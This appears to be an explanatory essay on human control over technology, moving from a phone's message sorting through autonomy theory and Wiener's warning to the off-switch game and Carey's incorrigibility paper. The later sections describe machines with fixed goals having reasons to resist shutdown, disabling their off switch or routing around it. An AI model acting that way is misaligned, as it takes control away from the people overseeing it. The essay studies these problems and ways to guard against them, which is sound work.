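# Human agency and control over everyday technology, from thermostats to AI agents

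## What agency and control mean, and the different senses of "what people want"

Human agency is a person's ability to act on their own reasons and so affect what happens to them. Tools have always extended that ability, and with most tools, such as a hammer, the user directly controls what the tool does. Much of today's everyday technology makes some of the choices itself. A smart thermostat sets the temperature, a social media feed selects the next post, and an AI assistant may choose the wording of an email or the flight to book. Each of these systems works toward a goal on somebody's behalf, and the person who lives with it often doesn't know what that goal is.

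Suppose Ines has a phone that used to list her messages by arrival time. Since an update, it ranks messages by how likely she is to answer them within five minutes. A group chat with colleagues, mostly jokes, is now at the top nearly every day. Her brother's long messages about their mother's care sink to the bottom because Ines leaves them until the evening, when she has time to think. She can still scroll down to any message, and a setting four menus deep restores the old order.

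If control means the degree to which what happens depends on what she does, Ines has plenty of control over which message she opens and rather little over which one she sees first. In Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency*, a 2023 collection of expert opinions, the researcher Claude Fortin described such cases as layers of mediation. In Fortin's example, a phone puts one layer between two people who text each other, autocorrect adds a second, and an advertisement that pops up in response to their words adds a third. The sorting on Ines's phone is another such layer. Fortin argued that every added layer interferes with the user's control, because any of them can act as a filter or a distraction.

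Psychologists study something narrower, the sense of agency, which is the feeling of causing an outcome. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* gives the example of someone who flips a light switch and feels that they made the room brighter. Most research has dealt with bodily movements and their effects, and the paper proposes extending the concept to decisions. That might matter because when Ines taps a message and it opens, she is right to feel that she opened it, but she can't tell from that feeling who arranged the choice. The feeling can also differ from actual control. *Investigating the Prospective Sense of Agency* reports that the feeling depends partly on how easily people select an action, which has no bearing on what the action then does. If the same is true of phones, a list that makes choosing easy could make Ines feel more in control while the software does more of the choosing.

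### Three accounts of autonomy

Ines is free to open any message she likes, but that doesn't make her autonomous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), freedom concerns the ability to act without constraint, while autonomy concerns whether the desires that move a person are authentically their own. Philosophers disagree about what makes a desire someone's own.

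The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt looked for the answer in how a person's desires relate to each other. Ines has first-order desires, such as the desire to read the jokes. She may also have second-order volitions, which are wishes about which desire moves her to act. On Frankfurt's view, a person has a free will when the two agree. His unwilling addict lacks one because he takes the drug while wishing that his desire for it didn't move him. If Ines opens the joke chat every morning and wishes she didn't, she is mildly like the addict. If she opens it gladly, and is glad to be someone who does, she governs herself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy*, on strict accounts of this type people can be autonomous even when a desire is irresistible, and the origin of their higher-order attitudes is irrelevant. On those accounts, it makes no difference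 that the sorting fed Ines's habit.

Critics object to that last point. If manipulation can produce a first-order desire, it can presumably produce approval of that desire too, so the approval needs its own test, and so on without end. Frankfurt changed his account more than once in reply. He appealed first to a person's "decisive commitments" and later, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* records, to "satisfaction", an absence of restlessness or resistance. Satisfaction seems a poor test for phone use, because a maker who wants people to keep using a product has good reason to remove their restlessness. The philosopher John Christman's test seems more useful. He asks whether a person would feel alienated from a desire if she reflected on how it came about. One could run that test on Ines by showing her the sorting rule and a month of her own reading,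 and seeing whether she minds.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz based his account of autonomy on a person's whole life rather than on single desires. In *The Morality of Freedom*, he described the autonomous person as "part author of his own life". *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty* (Burra, 2016) explains his three conditions for autonomy: adequate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Raz used two invented characters to show what inadequate options are. The Man in the Pit can choose only among trivial things, and the Hounded Woman can think only about how to stay alive, so neither is autonomous. Ines isn't limited to trivial choices, but Raz also held that manipulation can violate autonomy without removing any options, because it subjects one person's will to another's. The company's purpose therefore matters.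 If it sorts messages to keep Ines in the app for longer, under Raz's account she has a complaint that she wouldn't have if a software bug had produced the same order.

Relational accounts, which feminist philosophers developed, make autonomy depend on social conditions. Some make the causal claim that upbringing and relationships build up or stunt the capacity for self-government. Others make the constitutive claim that certain social conditions are part of autonomy itself, so no amount of reflection is enough without them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* challenges Frankfurt with a standard case, Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his job, and counts her own wishes as less important than his. She defers to him without ambivalence, so she seems to be autonomous by Frankfurt's test.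 Many feminists resist that verdict. Marina Oshana, for example, holds that autonomous people must have actual power over the choices that shape their lives, however they feel about their situation. A relational theorist would ask about things outside Ines's head and her phone, such as whether her manager reads the joke chat and notices who stays silent.

The accounts differ most clearly when Ines is content. Suppose she has never heard of the five-minute rule and likes her phone as it is. By Frankfurt's test, nothing is wrong. By Raz's, the answer depends on why the company sorts messages as it does. A relational theorist may care little about the sorting and worry instead that a woman with a sick mother can't risk ignoring her colleagues before nine in the morning. Now suppose that Ines resents the sorting but gives in to it anyway, and that the company only meant to save her time. On Frankfurt's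 account she fails to govern herself, while on Raz's she is neither manipulated nor short of options.

Each view has drawbacks. An account that counts the Deferential Wife as non-autonomous risks treating people who accept restrictive lives as dupes, and it gives outsiders a reason to overrule them. The camps are also less distinct than they look. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* argues that Raz's own account is deeply relational. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall doubts that the difference in damage between interference by other people and natural obstacles is as large as philosophers commonly think. If he is right, the scheming company and the software bug are more alike.

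Wall also considers someone who always gets what they would have chosen but has no say in whether they get it. Wall thinks such a life lacks something, because living on one's own terms includes being able to make it go differently. A phone that sorted Ines's messages perfectly but gave her no way to change the order would fall short in this respect. Endorsement alone is also too weak a test for products that can shape what people endorse, so a workable definition of autonomy has to combine several of these ideas. From here on, autonomy means governing oneself by values one endorses on reflection, with adequate options and without manipulation.

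### Objectives and proxies

The sorting software is an optimising system, meaning it searches for whatever scores highest on a given measure. Its objective is the measure its makers build or train it to raise. On Ines's phone, it might estimate the probability that she will reply to each waiting message within five minutes and list the messages from highest probability to lowest. It would then record what she does and adjust its estimates for the next day.

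The company presumably chose five-minute replies as the objective because they are easy to count and are related to what its customers care about, namely not missing a message that matters. An objective that stands in for what people care about but omits part of it is a proxy. Suppose the software gives the joke chat a 90% chance of a quick reply and the brother's message 15%, so it lists the joke chat first. Ordering messages this way also puts them in order of importance only if the more important messages are more likely to get quick replies. For Ines the order is nearly the reverse, because she takes longest to answer the messages that matter most to her.

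More accurate estimates wouldn't fix this, because they would put the brother's messages at the bottom more reliably. People also tend to answer what they see first, so the joke chat gets some of its quick replies because it is at the top, and the software's records then seem to confirm that it belongs there. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote in 1960 that people had better be quite sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want.

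### Four kinds of preference

If the company dropped the proxy and had the phone do what Ines wants, it would still have to choose among at least four meanings of "what Ines wants", which lead to different lists.

Her stated preference is what she says she wants, in an instruction, a setting or a survey. Asked on a Sunday, Ines says that family comes first, and a phone that followed her words would keep her brother's messages at the top. This respects her as the person entitled to decide, but it is blunt, because she wasn't thinking of a morning when her brother sends photographs of a dog and a colleague writes that their meeting has moved forward by an hour.

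Her revealed preference is what an observer infers from her choices. She opens the jokes first and answers them fastest, so the jokes go on top, and the phone stays as it is. This method is attractive because choosing requires giving something up, which merely stating a preference does not. But the inference can be wrong. Ines answers her brother slowly because she takes him seriously, and the software can't distinguish that from indifference. She also made her choices in a list that the software had already arranged. Wall discusses "enticing" options, which people predictably take up when offered and which can lead them away from plans they care about. Adding one to a person's options may set back their autonomy, even though choosing it would still be counted as a satisfied preference in a record of clicks.

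An informed preference is what Ines would want if she knew the relevant facts and had thought about them. This morning her brother sent a message asking whether she can take their mother to hospital at two o'clock. If Ines knew that, she would want it above everything else today, whatever she said on Sunday and whatever she usually clicks. Informed preference is probably the closest of the four to what people hope for from a good assistant, but nobody can observe it. Somebody has to estimate what she would think, and the estimate may reflect the estimator's idea of a sensible person more than it reflects Ines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar worry about moral theories that rest on hypothetical reflection: once the theorist assumes that the reflecting person is reasonable, the verdict belongs to an idealised self rather than the actual one. Acting on such a verdict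 against Ines's will, for her own good, would be paternalism.

An adaptive preference is one that a person forms because better options are out of reach. The political theorist Jon Elster's example is the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that he never wanted them. Elster distinguished this from learning by treating it as an unconscious process. Suppose the next update removes the setting that restores the old order. Ines grumbles for a week, but a year later she says that she prefers the sorted list and uses it without complaint. Judging by her words and her behaviour, the list should stay as it is. But she may have learned that sorting suits her, or she may have stopped wanting what she can't have. The phone's records would look the same either way, so the only good test is to give her the old list back for a while.

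So an adaptive preference is a reason to doubt an instruction Ines has already given, by word or by click, rather than a fourth instruction to the phone. Philosophers disagree about how strong a reason it is. Some treat adaptive preferences as the clearest case of non-autonomous ones, but Serene Khader holds that they can be compatible with autonomy, and Marilyn Friedman argues that even a preference formed under severe constraint can reflect what people most care about. On either of those views, the company couldn't dismiss Ines's contentment just because it had removed the alternative. Arguably, it would still owe her the alternative, since restoring it wouldn't override anyone.

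A default is what a system does when the user has chosen nothing, whether or not anyone has worked out what the user wants. In the same Pew collection, Barrett Caldwell, an engineering professor at Purdue University, predicted that companies would offer people control over automated decisions and that most people wouldn't use it unless doing so was easy and cheap. If he is right, most phones like Ines's will show messages in the default order.

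### What people say about their control

Surveys give a rough idea of how common Ines's position is. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 US adults between June 9 and 15, 2025, for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. Of these, 61% wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, 17% were comfortable with the control they had, and 21% weren't sure. Only 13% thought they had substantial control over whether AI enters their lives, and 57% thought they had little or none. Still, 73% would let AI help with daily activities at least a little, though only 13% would let it help a lot.

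In an April 2025 comparison by Pew Research Center, people who work on AI wanted more control about as often as the general public did. This suggests that the wish for control isn't due to unfamiliarity.

| | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Want more control over AI in their lives | 55% | 57% |
| Comfortable with the control they have | 19% | 38% |
| Not sure | 26% | 4% |
| Feel they have little or no control | 59% | 46% |

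Knowledge seems to reduce uncertainty more than it reduces the wish for control. Where experts work may matter too. Of those at universities, 61% wanted more control, compared with 50% of those at private companies, although both groups felt an equal lack of control.

In a newer poll, the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked 2,140 US adults about government rather than private life. The poll ran on September 24–28, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important that the US government make sure AI stays under human control, and 64% thought AI was developing too fast, the Texas broadcaster KSAT reported in October. This is a different kind of control, because a government could keep powerful AI systems under human command while Ines's phone went on sorting her messages however its maker liked. A Minnesota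 truck driver among those interviewed had both kinds in mind when he said of AI's direction, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

These numbers measure stated preferences and feelings of control, not how much control people actually have. Changes over time are still informative when Pew repeats a question, and the share wanting more control rose by six points in a year. People may not have the right technology in mind when they answer. In the April 2025 report, 79% of the experts believed that Americans interact with AI several times a day or more, while 27% of adults said that they did. Someone in Ines's position might never count her message list as AI, so her answer about control over AI would leave it out. "More control" is also vague. It could mean an off switch, a better settings page, an explanation or a law, and people can say yes to it in a survey without giving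 anything up.

### Four questions to ask of a system

We can ask about control more directly by looking at the system and what its users can do. The four questions below are for comparing the cases that follow. They are not an established scale, and none of the philosophers above proposed them.

1. Can people know what the system pursues? Ines can see the order of her messages but not the rule that produces it. The company labelled the feature "smart sorting" and never published the five-minute measure.
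2. Can they steer it? Barely. She can have the company's order or the order of arrival, and she has no means of putting her brother first.
3. Can they refuse it or stop it? Yes, if she finds the setting, and for as long as the company keeps it there.
4. Do they have a say in its defaults? No. The company switched the sorting on for every owner at once, and most of them will probably never open the fourth menu.

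## Wiener's warning of 1960: be sure of the purpose you give a machine

Ines never chose the purpose of her message list, but Norbert Wiener worried more about people who choose a machine's purpose themselves and still get something they never wanted. In a 1949 essay that *The New York Times* turned down, he predicted that machines would do what people asked and "not what we ought to ask them to do", according to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*. Wiener (1960) made the full argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, which took stock of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. The article appeared in *Science* on May 6, 1960, and grew out of a lecture he had given in Chicago the previous December.

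### Machines that outrun their makers

Wiener argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this can make them both effective and dangerous. He rejected the belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in, which many people took to mean that humans can always interfere with what a machine does.

Wiener's evidence was a checkers program that Arthur Samuel had written at IBM. Such a program scores each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as the number of pieces and how freely they can move, and then plays the move with the highest score. If the weights never change, a trick that beats the program once will always beat it. A learning program stops from time to time, reviews its past games and looks for the weights that best fit the games it won. As Wiener explained in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), the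 relative importance of commanding the board, mobility and number of pieces might come out as 10:3:2 instead of 9:4:4. After 10 to 20 hours of play, the program could beat Samuel with play he hadn't foreseen. Samuel was no checkers expert, and he learned to win again after some further instruction.

Wiener conceded that people can probably come to understand any machine they build. But the machine may have finished its task by then, so criticism of what it does "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". He compared this to a driver who sees a wall but can't react before the car hits it. Learning makes the delay worse, because the designer no longer has a working understanding of many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions, and so is badly placed to foresee harm outside the game it is playing.

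Wiener argued that an off switch may not be enough, because the person in charge of a fast machine may not know until too late that it is time to use it. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles and motor nerves may work perfectly well, but he lacks information about the position of his own limbs. He can't tell whether he is about to fall, so he can't stand up. The sorcerer's apprentice has a related problem. He enchants a broom to fetch water, can't remember the words that stop it, and nearly drowns before his master comes home. Wiener pointed out that even if the words were somewhere in the master's books, the boy might drown while he looked for them.

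Wiener's example of a bottle factory is closer to ordinary life. The owner programs the factory for maximum productivity, and it makes so many unsellable bottles that he goes bankrupt before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier.

These examples support different parts of the argument. The checkers program was the only real machine among them, and its purpose was never in doubt because anyone can see who has won a game of checkers. It is good evidence that a maker can fail to foresee a machine's strategy, but it doesn't show what happens when the goal is wrong. The bottle factory does have a wrong goal, but it is hypothetical. Its owner would also have plenty of time in six months to notice the problem if he checked his warehouse, so his problem is closer to ataxia than to the driver's slow reactions.

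Wiener's gravest example combines a wrong goal with high speed. He thought it quite likely that someone would use a learning machine to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" even as the country was destroyed.

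### The rule and its condition

The last of Wiener's stories is W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw*. A sergeant major brings back from India a talisman that grants three wishes to each of three owners. His friend takes it and wishes for £200. Soon afterwards, a man from the factory where the friend's son works tells the family that the son has died in the machinery. The company admits no responsibility but offers them £200 in consolation. The father then wishes his son back, a ghost knocks at the door, and he uses his last wish to make it go away.

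After this story Wiener stated his rule, which sounds broader than it is when people quote only the end. It applies to a machine that we "cannot efficiently interfere" with after starting it, because it acts too quickly and irreversibly for us to get the information we need to step in before it finishes. If we use such a machine, he wrote, "we had better be quite sure" that the purpose we give it is the one we really desire "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

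The condition leaves two ways to avoid disaster. People can give the machine a better purpose, or they can improve their chance of intervening, which makes a mistaken purpose less dangerous. Wiener asked for both. Earlier in the article, he had written that our understanding of machines should in general develop at the same pace as their performance. That demand concerns people's ability to intervene in time, not their choice of goals.

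*God and Golem, Inc.* says more about intervention. Wiener observed that people usually get what they want by comparing each intermediate result with what they expected and turning back if it looks wrong, so the feedback "goes through us". If the feedback is instead built into a machine that nobody can inspect until it reaches the final goal, people lose the chance to turn back. He said he would hate to ride in the first automobile steered by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle he could use to take over.

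Wiener was less impressed by "failsafe" devices, which make a machine break down harmlessly, like a pump that empties itself instead of exploding. They are useful against dangers the engineer already understands, but worth very little against unrecognised ones. An unforeseen strategy is a danger of the second kind, so he preferred to keep a person involved throughout. A translation machine, for example, could offer several versions of each sentence for an expert to choose from. He thought medical diagnosis should work the same way, because a machine that completed it without a doctor would sooner or later cause "much ill health and many deaths".

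### Does a machine only carry out its maker's intentions?

Samuel, whose program Wiener had used as evidence, replied in *Science* on September 16, 1960. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). A machine has no will, he argued, and apart from the occasional malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own, specified in advance, or derived from them by rules the programmer also specified. Samuel held that to believe otherwise is to believe in magic or to deny that people have a will of their own.

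This objection is somewhat persuasive against parts of Wiener's article. Wiener compared machines to Greek philosophers enslaved by less intelligent Romans. He argued that a machine can't be both completely intelligent and completely subservient, and that machines come closer to dominating people as they improve. The comparison suggests a machine with a will of its own, and the checkers program showed no sign of one.

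The rest of Wiener's argument doesn't depend on the machine having a will, though. Nobody typed in the checkers program's new weights, but they followed from Samuel's rules and the record of past games, so he could fairly say that he had put them in. Wiener granted in 1964 that this is true "in one sense". But Samuel could have put them in without foreseeing the program's new habits, and if he had foreseen them all, he should have had no difficulty beating it. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, expressed Samuel's view by calling a computer's conclusions the logical consequences of its data and program. That is a poor reason for calm, because the logical consequences of what people have said often surprise them. Someone who knows the rules of chess perfectly, for example, may have no idea who is winning a game.

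The bottle factory is harder for Samuel to deal with, because it ruins its owner by carrying out its instruction faithfully. Samuel's reply treats what the programmer specified and what the programmer intended as the same thing. Wiener's warning is about the cases where they differ, in which a machine can do harm even if it adds nothing of its own.

Samuel's argument about responsibility was stronger. If a machine puts out only what people have put in, they can't blame the machine. Wiener agreed with him on this point. In *God and Golem, Inc.* he described a wish to escape blame for a dangerous decision by handing the decision to a device that seems objective and that nobody fully understands. Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* has as its epigraph a line of Wiener's saying that the danger to society comes from "what man makes of" the machine.

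Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments for a mathematician in Pittsburgh, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and that his fears had proved "largely unjustified". But he also quoted a remark from Wiener's calmer years, that machines are dangerous only as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", and called that conclusion still valid. A factory that keeps making bottles because its owner gave it a foolish target seems to fit that description. By then the two men's views differed mostly in how much harm they expected.

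Twenty years without a catastrophe is some evidence on that question, though weaker than Samuel thought. Wiener's rule concerns machines that people can't interrupt in time, and we learn little about those from a good record with machines that people can interrupt. The rule is also hard to test, because nobody would want to run an experiment with a machine they couldn't stop in time.

### A theorem about incomplete objectives

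The warning can also be stated mathematically, without the argument about wills. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled a person who cares about *L* goods. More of any good is always better, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The person can change the world only through a robot, which maximizes an objective that counts only *J* of the goods, where *J* is smaller than *L*. The objective is therefore a proxy for what the person wants, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examined what happens to the goods it leaves out.

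Suppose that Ines lets an app plan ten free hours a week, which she can spend on exercise, friends or rest. The true value of her week is the sum of the square roots of the hours she spends on each, so each extra hour of an activity adds less than the one before. The best plan is an even split, which gives 3 × √(10/3), or about 5.48. However, her watch records only exercise, so the app counts only exercise. She starts with one hour of exercise, and the app moves hours from friends and rest until all ten are exercise, which gives √10, or about 3.16.

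| Exercise (what the app counts) | Friends | Rest | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.24 |
| 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 5.48 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 5.28 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 4.83 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.16 |

The app's score rises in every row. Ines's week also gets better at first, because she was short of exercise, and after a fortnight she might well recommend the app to her colleagues. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in an example about recommending content, with four goods: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. If the designers count only two of these, whichever two they are, true value eventually drops below where it started.

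Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every good that the objective omits ends up at its minimum. For friends and rest the minimum is zero hours, so Ines can't do worse than 3.16. The second theorem is about unlimited losses, which require that at least one omitted good can fall a long way. For any level of value, however low, the robot ends up below it if an omitted good's minimum is low enough, whichever goods the objective counts and whatever method the robot uses to raise the objective. Suppose that friends and rest can go into debt, as sleep can, and that each hour of debt takes away one unit of value. An app that borrows 100 hours from each has 210 hours for exercise. Those hours are worth about 14.5, and the debts take away 200.

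The second theorem also needs a condition called compactness. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns usually produce this condition. If the true value of Ines's week were just the total number of hours, every split would be worth ten, the condition would fail, and an app that counted only exercise would do her no harm.

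There are also several ways to avoid the loss when compactness holds, and the simplest is to set a floor. If the app can't cut friends or rest below two hours each, it stops at 5.28, slightly better than where Ines began. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered a stricter version in which the robot keeps every omitted good exactly where it was, so any gain in the objective is a real gain. But with a full week, the app couldn't do anything under that rule, and they admit that it is hard to make a robot leave alone a large set of things that nobody has listed.

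Their other solution is to let the person change the objective, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. This doesn't help if the robot destroys a great deal of an omitted good for a tiny gain, because then the only safe move is to switch it off at once. So they assumed an efficient robot, which gives up no more of the omitted goods than it needs to increase the counted ones. If the person always has it pursue the goods where a little more is worth most at that moment, improvement is guaranteed, provided that the robot doesn't change the world too quickly for the person to react. This proviso is close to Wiener's condition. If the app adds an hour of exercise each week, Ines can look at her calendar on Sundays and stop it near the even split, where an extra hour is worth the same everywhere, but she can't do that if it fills the whole year overnight.

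Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assumed that the person sees the entire state of the world at every check. Wiener's ataxia patient doesn't, and Ines might not either. She could see her hours of exercise on the watch long before she noticed that her friends had stopped calling. The theorem also describes what happens eventually, with no date attached, and a weak or slow product might never get past the period when the proxy does some good.

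### How many exceptions a wish would need

More careful wording might not have protected the father in Jacobs's story. If he had asked for £200 on condition that his son stayed alive, the paw might have taken the son's hand and paid compensation for that. If he had also ruled out injuries to his family, the money could have come from a neighbour's death. Each exception closes one route to the £200, and he would have to think of the routes in advance. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell compare this to writing contracts. No contract covers every situation, because drafters make mistakes, thinking through unlikely cases takes time, and some terms are hard to enforce.

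Knowing what goal a system pursues therefore protects people less than it may seem to. The owner of the bottle factory knew its goal was maximum productivity, since he had chosen it, but he didn't foresee what that would lead to, and a clearer label on the machine wouldn't have helped him do so.

People also learn part of what they want by seeing what they get. The father presumably didn't know there was any form in which he wouldn't want his son back until he heard the knocking. Similarly, Wiener didn't believe that linguists could write a complete set of rules for translating well, but he trusted an expert to recognise a good translation. Someone who can't list the exceptions to a wish can often spot one when it comes up, but this only helps if there is still time to act. Wants also change, and Wiener thought that a society has to reconsider its old targets as circumstances change.

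If this is right, people can be "quite sure" of the purpose they give a machine when it plays checkers, but in few other cases. Wiener's rule is then mostly a reason not to start a machine that nobody can stop, unless its purpose is as clear as winning a board game.

The paw is arguably an unusually bad servant. A friend whom the father asked for £200 would know without being told not to sacrifice the son to get it. Wiener expected machines to be as literal-minded as magic, and some present-day AI agents do still take instructions too literally, but machines don't have to work this way. A machine that remained uncertain of its objective could treat the wish as a clue to what the father wanted, which would give it a reason to ask him before it did anything at the factory.

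## The off-switch game: a machine that treats instructions as evidence

Wiener wanted people to be sure of a machine's purpose before starting one they couldn't stop. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, assumes they will rarely be sure. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from them.

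Russell's target is what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people set an objective and the machine does the rest. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he argues that this works for puzzles and board games but not for most of life, where people can rarely state their objectives completely and correctly. He would replace it with three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
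2. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Uncertainty about its objective changes how a machine behaves only if the machine can still receive evidence while it is running. If it could never find out more, it would do best to pursue the average of the objectives it considered possible, just as if someone had given it that average as a fixed goal. An instruction is evidence, and so is someone reaching for the off switch. If Ines tells such a phone on Sunday that family comes first, it can still learn more on Monday from her impatience with the dog photographs.

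### Games in which only one player knows the goal

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned the idea into a two-player game, now usually called an assistance game. The human knows how much each outcome is worth to her. The robot doesn't, so it assigns a probability to each set of values she might have. Both players receive the human's payoff, and each can see what the other does. The robot learns her desires without adopting them as its own, so if she makes coffee every morning, it should learn that she wants coffee without starting to want coffee itself.

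Because the human and the robot share a payoff, the human has a reason to teach. In one example, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to her and a paperclip 0.49. If nobody were watching, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that takes this as ordinary expert behaviour learns that she prefers staples but not how slight the preference is, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but a robot that understands she is teaching it will then make 50 of each, worth 50.

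So the best way to do a task can differ from the best way to show someone what you want. This is a problem for any product that learns from people who don't know they are teaching it. Ines might open her brother's messages first if she knew the phone was learning from the order.

People also teach machines by writing objectives down. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed treating a written objective as evidence about the intended one. In its example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests it on maps of grass and dirt and doesn't think about lava. A robot that takes her objective literally may drive through lava because the objective doesn't penalize it.

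Inverse reward design assumes that designers tend to write objectives that produce good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. On Alice's maps, an objective that forbids lava and one that ignores it would have produced the same behaviour, so whichever she wrote, the robot has no reason to favour either. It treats both as possible and picks the route with the best worst-case outcome, which goes around the lava.

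In simulations, the test maps were 5% lava. The robot that inferred Alice's intentions entered lava less often than the literal one, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted each patch of ground into a familiar type, because it could mistake lava for the target. The method's drawback is that the robot avoids anything its designer didn't consider, including an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be a better remedy.

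Ines's exercise app could use the same reasoning. She told it to count exercise in a week when she had four and a half hours each for friends and rest. Her instruction is decent evidence of what she wants in weeks like that, but almost no evidence of what she would want in a week with no time for friends, so the app should check with her before planning one.

### The off-switch game in numbers

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to resist being switched off even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. As Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot has three options. It can act at once and bypass the person, for example by disabling the switch or, as is usual in everyday products, by not asking. It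 can switch itself off. Or it can tell the person what it plans to do and wait for them to allow it or press the switch.

Suppose Ines's phone has found her brother's message about taking their mother to hospital at two o'clock, and a meeting at the same time. The phone could decline the meeting for her. Declining is worth +10 to Ines if she is going to the hospital, but −10 if her brother has since found another driver, because she would miss a meeting she needed to attend. The phone assigns these possibilities probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

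- Declining the meeting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Doing nothing, which stands for switching off, is worth 0.
- Asking Ines is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 if she always judges correctly, because she approves the plan when it helps and stops it when it would do harm.

The phone does best by asking, even though its own estimate favours declining. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, in general, if the person judges correctly, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine's estimate allows for both benefit and harm. The machine does not need a built-in tendency to obey, because the person's answer gives it useful information about its own objective.

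But people make mistakes. Suppose Ines gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whichever answer is right. A helpful plan then goes ahead with probability 1 − *e*, which contributes 6 − 6*e*. A harmful plan goes ahead with probability *e*, which takes away 4*e*. Asking is therefore worth 6 − 10*e*. If she errs one time in ten, that is 5, still well above the 2 the phone gets by acting without her. Above *e* = 0.4, the phone does better by acting without her. At *e* = 0.5, her answer is a coin toss and gives the phone no information about whether the plan is helpful.

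The threshold moves as the phone becomes more confident:

| Probability that declining is right | Value of acting | Value of asking if Ines never errs | Error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

In every row, the phone should ask only if Ines is wrong less often than its own best guess would be. The machine therefore defers only while it is uncertain and the person's judgement is informative. Sometimes it shouldn't defer, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But the calculation relies on the machine's estimates of its own accuracy and the person's, so a phone that wrongly puts its confidence at 0.95 will act without asking a fairly careful adult.

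Making a machine as uncertain as possible doesn't fix this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes a machine less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has more options to choose from. Asking also takes people's time, which the game leaves out. If each question causes Ines one unit of annoyance, a phone that is rightly 95% sure should go ahead, because asking would benefit her by at most half a unit.

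A larger omission, for consumer products, is that the robot in these games has no interests of its own, which Russell stresses when he compares it with an employee. Ines's phone comes from a company that does have interests. If the phone's payoff includes the time she spends in the app, the theorem no longer implies that the phone has a reason to ask whether she would like to spend less.

### When the machine has the wrong model

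*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that a single programming error can remove a machine's incentive to obey. In its example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with even odds, depending on what the person wants. One machine in ten has a sign error and computes the −50 as +54, so it rates the risky action above the safe one whatever the person wants. Even if it is quite uncertain about her preferences, nothing she tells it, including an order to shut down, can change its choice. The −50 outcome occurs in 5% of cases, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Since no machine in the example ever achieves more than 2, people would do better not to switch any of them on.

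If the machine is instead built to obey the shutdown order automatically, the person can order the safe action and shut the machine down if it does anything else, which is worth 0.9 on average. The faulty machine will still get around the switch if it finds a route on which the switch doesn't work. Carey therefore argued for a small shutdown module that engineers can verify and that works even when the rest of the program is badly wrong. The machine should also have no incentive to remove it. He thought this feasible within the assistance-game framework. His paper is more a case for adding a second safeguard than for abandoning the first. Ordinary products could easily adopt the advice, since a plain switch works without a theory of what its user wants.

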